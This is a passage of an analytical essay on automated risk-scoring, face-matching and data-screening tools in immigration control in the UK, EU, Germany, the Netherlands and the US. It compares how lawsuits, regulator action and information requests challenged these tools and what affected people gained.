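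In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, and the next month it introduced a partly automated tool called CARS. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) found 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that were used to send applications to senior officers. Each profile combined nationality with other characteristics, so, unlike the automatic red rating, none marked an application as complex because of nationality alone.

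Some profiles were still very broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied at a particular centre for a six-month visit visa. The justification was that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Thirteen profiles were overdue for review, by up to 65 weeks, and another 13 had no review date. The tool also sorted people by age under a rule missing from the published guidance.

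The old feedback loop still exists in a narrower form. A nationality can now go on the list because many of its members claim asylum or because officials refuse many of their applications under rules on false statements and deception. Examining a group more closely will uncover more deception in it, even if other groups lie just as often.

Neal nevertheless concluded that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and that officers generally decided applications on their merits. But complex applications took longer, so a match could still make someone miss a wedding. The Home Office has since extended the approach beyond visitors. Its *Complexity application routing solution* (2023) applied it to students from August 2023, and guidance issued in April 2025 added refugee family reunion, marriage and family visas.

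A minister told Parliament that neither the streaming tool nor CARS used AI (Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*). If that is right, a law regulating only AI would not have covered either of them.

### What information requests revealed about IPIC

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool deals with people who are already liable to detention or removal, and recommends which cases officials should act on and how. *Immigration AI in 2025* (Kapadia, 2025) describes it as part of what followed the streaming tool, but IPIC does a different job and has been in wide use since about 2019–20, so the two tools overlapped.

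Little was publicly known about IPIC until Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making freedom of information requests. The group then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that IPIC applies "business rules" to personal data that can include health, vulnerabilities, criminal records and the location history of people who wear GPS tags. Officials can filter cases by ten criteria, including nationality. The Home Office had not told the people concerned that it was using the tool.

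The documents also showed that the software makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection, and so less time to notice that they were wrong to accept. The documents do not show how often officials wrongly accept recommendations, because the Home Office has not published acceptance rates alongside a check of whether the recommendations were right.

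The department refused to say exactly which actions IPIC can recommend, arguing that migrants would submit false information to get a better result. Privacy International calls this illogical, since knowing that a tool can recommend deportation does not tell anyone how to avoid it. The objection is persuasive as a case for releasing the list of possible actions, but weaker as a case for releasing the rules. In a decision on a separate request, the ICO accepted that releasing more about how IPIC identifies and sorts cases could prejudice immigration control.

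Faulty records make this secrecy more harmful. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a Home Office database contained errors affecting more than 76,000 people, including "merged identities" that mixed up different people's details. People who do not know that IPIC has used their file have little reason to check it for someone else's conviction.

In August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which helps decide how long people on immigration bail must wear GPS tags. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so limited in places that some decisions may be fully automated. The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to make their use lawful. It has some reason for optimism, because the ICO had already ruled against the Home Office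 over GPS tagging.

No decision on the complaint appears to have been published. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the Home Office's tools in October 2026. Officials often cite national security when they refuse requests about such systems, according to EIN's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, and the public can't tell whether Cerberus, a border risk assessment project, uses fixed rules or machine learning.

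The ICO has acted on another border system. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced an older border database with a watchlist system called Helios. A team had corrected errors in the old database in real time, but border staff could not amend Helios records and had no proper way to report mistakes. The Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

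In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. A temporary reporting channel opened only in October 2025. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Officers had wrongly detained some travellers for extra checks because of inaccurate records. The regulator issued a formal reprimand but no fine on 25 November 2026, according to ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

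### The European ruling on passenger data

The EU's system for screening airline passengers was public knowledge because a published 2016 directive required it, but finding someone who could challenge it was difficult. Belgium's Constitutional Court allows associations to seek the annulment of laws that affect their purpose. In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights organisation, used this rule to challenge the Belgian law that implemented the directive. The Belgian judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, the only court that can declare a directive invalid.

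In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that many national practices became unlawful. States may screen passengers only to fight terrorism and serious crime connected with air travel. They may screen passengers on all flights within the EU only when they face a real terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular routes. They may not keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep a passenger's data only if they have objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk.

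The court also ruled that officials must fix the screening criteria in advance and that a machine-learning system may not change them without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can establish why a program flagged a passenger, she cannot decide whether to sue and a court cannot properly check the result. An agency might still use machine learning to find patterns in past cases and then have officials write fixed criteria, although lawyers disagree about how far the ruling allows this.

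An official must individually review every hit using clear and objective criteria before anyone acts on it, and the official's conclusion prevails over the software's result. The screening criteria must also take account of facts in a passenger's favour. This is stricter than the usual promise of a human in the loop, because an agency must define what reviewers should check and record enough for someone else to verify the review.

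If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine "both all the grounds and the evidence" behind the decision. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. As Verfassungsblog points out, the court did not clearly define state security, so a government that reads the term broadly could keep much of the evidence from the passenger.

States have changed their practices slowly. In December 2022 a court in Wiesbaden found that German police had unlawfully processed passengers' data, and in October 2023 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, was still urging governments to amend their laws. Large-scale screening has continued, and Germany checked more passengers in 2025 than in 2024.

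Governments defend the system as a way to find suspects whom police do not yet know by name. The Court of Justice accepted that aim, so the Ligue did not get the directive struck down. The ruling limited how long states can keep passengers' data and gave passengers better legal arguments for a challenge. It did not require states to trace people whom earlier searches had wrongly flagged.

### Research documents that stayed secret

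Patrick Breyer, a German politician who became a member of the European Parliament in 2019, wanted to know how officials had judged the ethics and legality of iBorderCtrl, the experimental lie detector. In November 2018 he asked the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the project's funding, for its documents on the project. EU law lets any citizen or resident make such a request and sue if an agency refuses, so he did not have to show that the lie detector had harmed him.

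The agency released some material but withheld much of the rest to protect the companies and universities that had developed the system. In December 2021 the EU's General Court partly agreed with Breyer. The agency had to reconsider passages that discussed law and ethics in general terms, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the developers' technology. It could withhold descriptions of methods and technical features, and the ethical and legal assessments closely tied to them.

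Breyer appealed, arguing that the public should be able to debate a publicly funded lie detector before any government bought it. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in September 2023. The judges recognised a public interest in the research results, but held that publications and other reports required by the funding agreement could satisfy it. They did not think this interest outweighed the developers' commercial interests.

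The developers' argument is reasonable for source code or a design that a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for an assessment of whether the system breaches travellers' rights, since competitors would gain little from reading it. The ruling also creates a timing problem. Public debate is more effective while officials can still redirect the money, but the published results come near the end of a project. By the time of the final judgment, iBorderCtrl had been over for four years.

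The case established that agencies must separate general ethical and legal discussion from trade secrets instead of withholding a whole document. It did not decide whether lie detection at borders is lawful, and it gave nothing to the travellers who had taken part in the trials.

### Searching asylum seekers' phones in Germany

Since 2017 German law has allowed the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees to search the phones of asylum seekers who have no valid passport. Staff connect the phone to a computer, and software extracts data such as the country codes of calls and contacts, the languages of messages and the places where the owner took photographs. The software turns these into a report on where the owner may come from. The office stores the report, and the official who decides the asylum claim can see it only if one of the office's lawyers approves.

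The law was public, but the results were not widely known until the end of 2019, when the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German organisation that runs strategic lawsuits, published a study based on parliamentary answers, training material and asylum files. By the government's own figures, more than half of the searches produced nothing usable, and only about 2 per cent contradicted what the applicant had said. Even a contradiction might have an innocent explanation, since a refugee may have bought a used phone or lived in several countries on the way to Germany.

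GFF could not sue in its own name over searches of other people's phones, so it supported lawsuits by three refugees whose phones had been searched. When one of them, an Afghan woman, registered in 2019, officials made her unlock her phone even though she had given them a marriage certificate and an identity document without biometric data. A Berlin court ruled for her in June 2021, and the government appealed directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

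The office argued that a phone may be the best evidence of identity when someone has no passport, and that an early search gives the interviewer useful information in time for the interview. In February 2023 the court held that officials must first try less intrusive methods, such as examining other documents or asking an interpreter about the applicant's dialect. They had not done so, which made it unlawful to read her phone, analyse the data or store the report.

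The ruling stopped officials from routinely searching phones at registration, but left their power to search them in place. In February 2024 parliament extended that power to data in online storage, as part of a law to speed up deportations, though officials must still justify the intrusion. The Afghan woman obtained a declaration that the office had acted unlawfully, but the judgment did not require the office to check its archive for other applicants whose phones it had searched without trying less intrusive methods.

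### The leaked Dutch visa profiles

In April 2023 Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *NRC* disclosed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been profiling short-stay visa applicants since 2015. Its system calculated a risk score from characteristics including nationality, sex and age. Applications with high scores went through more intensive checks, which could delay them.

The journalists had obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 the ministry's own data protection officer advised it to immediately stop profiling people by nationality and sex because of the risk of discrimination, but the ministry continued to do so. An applicant who received a late answer could not have known that a score had caused the delay, let alone that the officer had warned against the method.

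The ministry replied that the score only helped it allocate staff time, and that an official assessed every application individually. Britain defended the streaming tool in the same way. The objection to both defences is that closer examination can itself lead to more refusals.

Members of the Dutch parliament questioned the government about the disclosure, but no court appears to have ruled on the system. The Dutch and British cases both began with a hidden score based partly on nationality. The main difference was that JCWI had a lawsuit under way, and the Home Office would soon have had to justify its tool to a judge. The Dutch ministry faced bad publicity but no court date. Nothing published suggests that the ministry contacted past applicants with high scores or offered to review their refusals.

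### Mobile Fortify on American streets

The American government has given immigration officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that uses face matching developed for the border. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the app searches government records for a name, nationality and immigration status. The technology news site *404 Media* revealed the app in June 2025, citing leaked emails. It later reported, citing an internal manual, that the app could search about 200 million images.

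Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that gallery would return about 200 strangers. DHS says the app uses a deliberately high threshold, but it has not published the threshold or an error rate for photographs taken in the street, where light and angles are poor.

According to *WIRED*, DHS approved the app quickly in spring 2025, after ending central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. DHS was also dismantling its civil rights office at the time. A privacy document obtained by *404 Media* shows that people cannot decline a scan and that the government may keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they are American citizens. In January 2026 the department's public list of AI systems recorded that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 but had not finished assessing its impact.

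In October 2025 immigration officers detained a woman in Oregon and scanned her face twice with an app. An officer later testified that the app had returned two different names, and *404 Media* reported that both were wrong. Because the names differed, at least one match had to be false, so after the second scan the officers should have known not to rely on the first. The woman was already in handcuffs, unlike a traveller with a bad match at an airport, who can offer a passport and fingerprints at a desk.

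Her lawsuit became a wider challenge to arrests without a warrant in Oregon, and in February 2026 a federal judge restricted them. The order did not ban the app, but it may protect people from some false matches, because officers making an arrest without a warrant must now have specific reasons to believe that the person is likely to escape before they can get one.

Nicole Cleland, a volunteer who observed immigration officers in Minnesota, said in a court declaration that an officer addressed her by name in January 2026 and told her that he had face recognition. Three days later the government revoked her membership of Global Entry, a programme that gives approved travellers faster passage through American airports. She could not prove that the scan led to the revocation, or that the officer had used Mobile Fortify. Officers might have identified her from her car's number plate. If the scan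 did lead to the revocation, she was harmed by a correct match, and a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented it.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in the same month over immigration enforcement, including its use of the app. In their complaint, they say officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. A state has more money and lawyers than a person stopped in the street, but it must show that federal officers harmed the state itself as well as its residents. By early 2026 no court had ruled on whether the app was lawful.

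Senators wrote to ICE in September 2025 asking about the app's accuracy, legal basis and use on citizens, and complained in November that they had received no proper answer. Civil liberties organisations have also requested records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can make such a request and sue if the agency does not respond in time, but the agency may withhold details of police techniques.

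DHS defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that helps officers confirm identity and immigration status accurately. It says the app searches only limited government records and does not collect images from social media. Quick identification could spare a citizen a trip to a detention centre, but that benefit depends on officers accepting evidence that a match is wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, has said that ICE told Congress an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that someone was not a citizen.

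### Comparing settlement, judgment and disclosure

| Case | Route | Time taken | What affected people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa streaming | Withdrawal before judgment | Months from the claim in 2020 | No known review of past refusals |
| Passenger data | Judgment | 2017 to 2022 | Shorter data retention and stronger grounds to sue |
| German phones | Judgment | 2020 to 2023 | A declaration for the claimant |
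| iBorderCtrl | Judgment on disclosure | Request in 2018, final ruling in 2023 | Nothing directly |
| Dutch visas | Leak to journalists | Eight years after profiling began | No known remedy |
| Helios | Regulator's investigation | October 2024 to November 2026 | About 5,000 wrong records removed |

Settlement was the quickest way to stop a tool. The Home Office could drop the streaming system without admitting that it was unlawful, which made it easier to settle. Because it made no such admission, nothing in the settlement prevented ministers from authorising a new list of nationalities 14 months later. Settling also spared JCWI the risk that a court would find the system lawful and set a precedent protecting similar ones.

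Judgments took years but gave reasons that other people could use. Passengers in Germany relied on a passenger data case that a Belgian organisation had brought, and regulators across the EU now cite it. The judges in the German phone case interpreted an ordinary statute, which parliament could amend. The passenger data ruling is harder for national governments to avoid because it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which their parliaments cannot change.

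Disclosure costs less than a lawsuit and is open to people with no legal claim. JCWI needed the documents before it could argue about nationality, and Privacy International needed them before it could complain about IPIC. Disclosure alone seldom forced an agency to stop. Its effect depended on a court, regulator or parliament acting on the documents, and agencies controlled how much they released and when.

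Only the Helios case led to a large number of corrected records, and it required neither a court victory nor a complaint from each traveller. Border staff could see the errors and needed somewhere to report them. After withdrawing the streaming tool, the Home Office could have done something similar by finding the applications rated red because of nationality and inviting the refused applicants to ask for a fresh decision. Many would no longer have wanted the visa, but some would still have had a reason to reply, because an old refusal can count against a later application.
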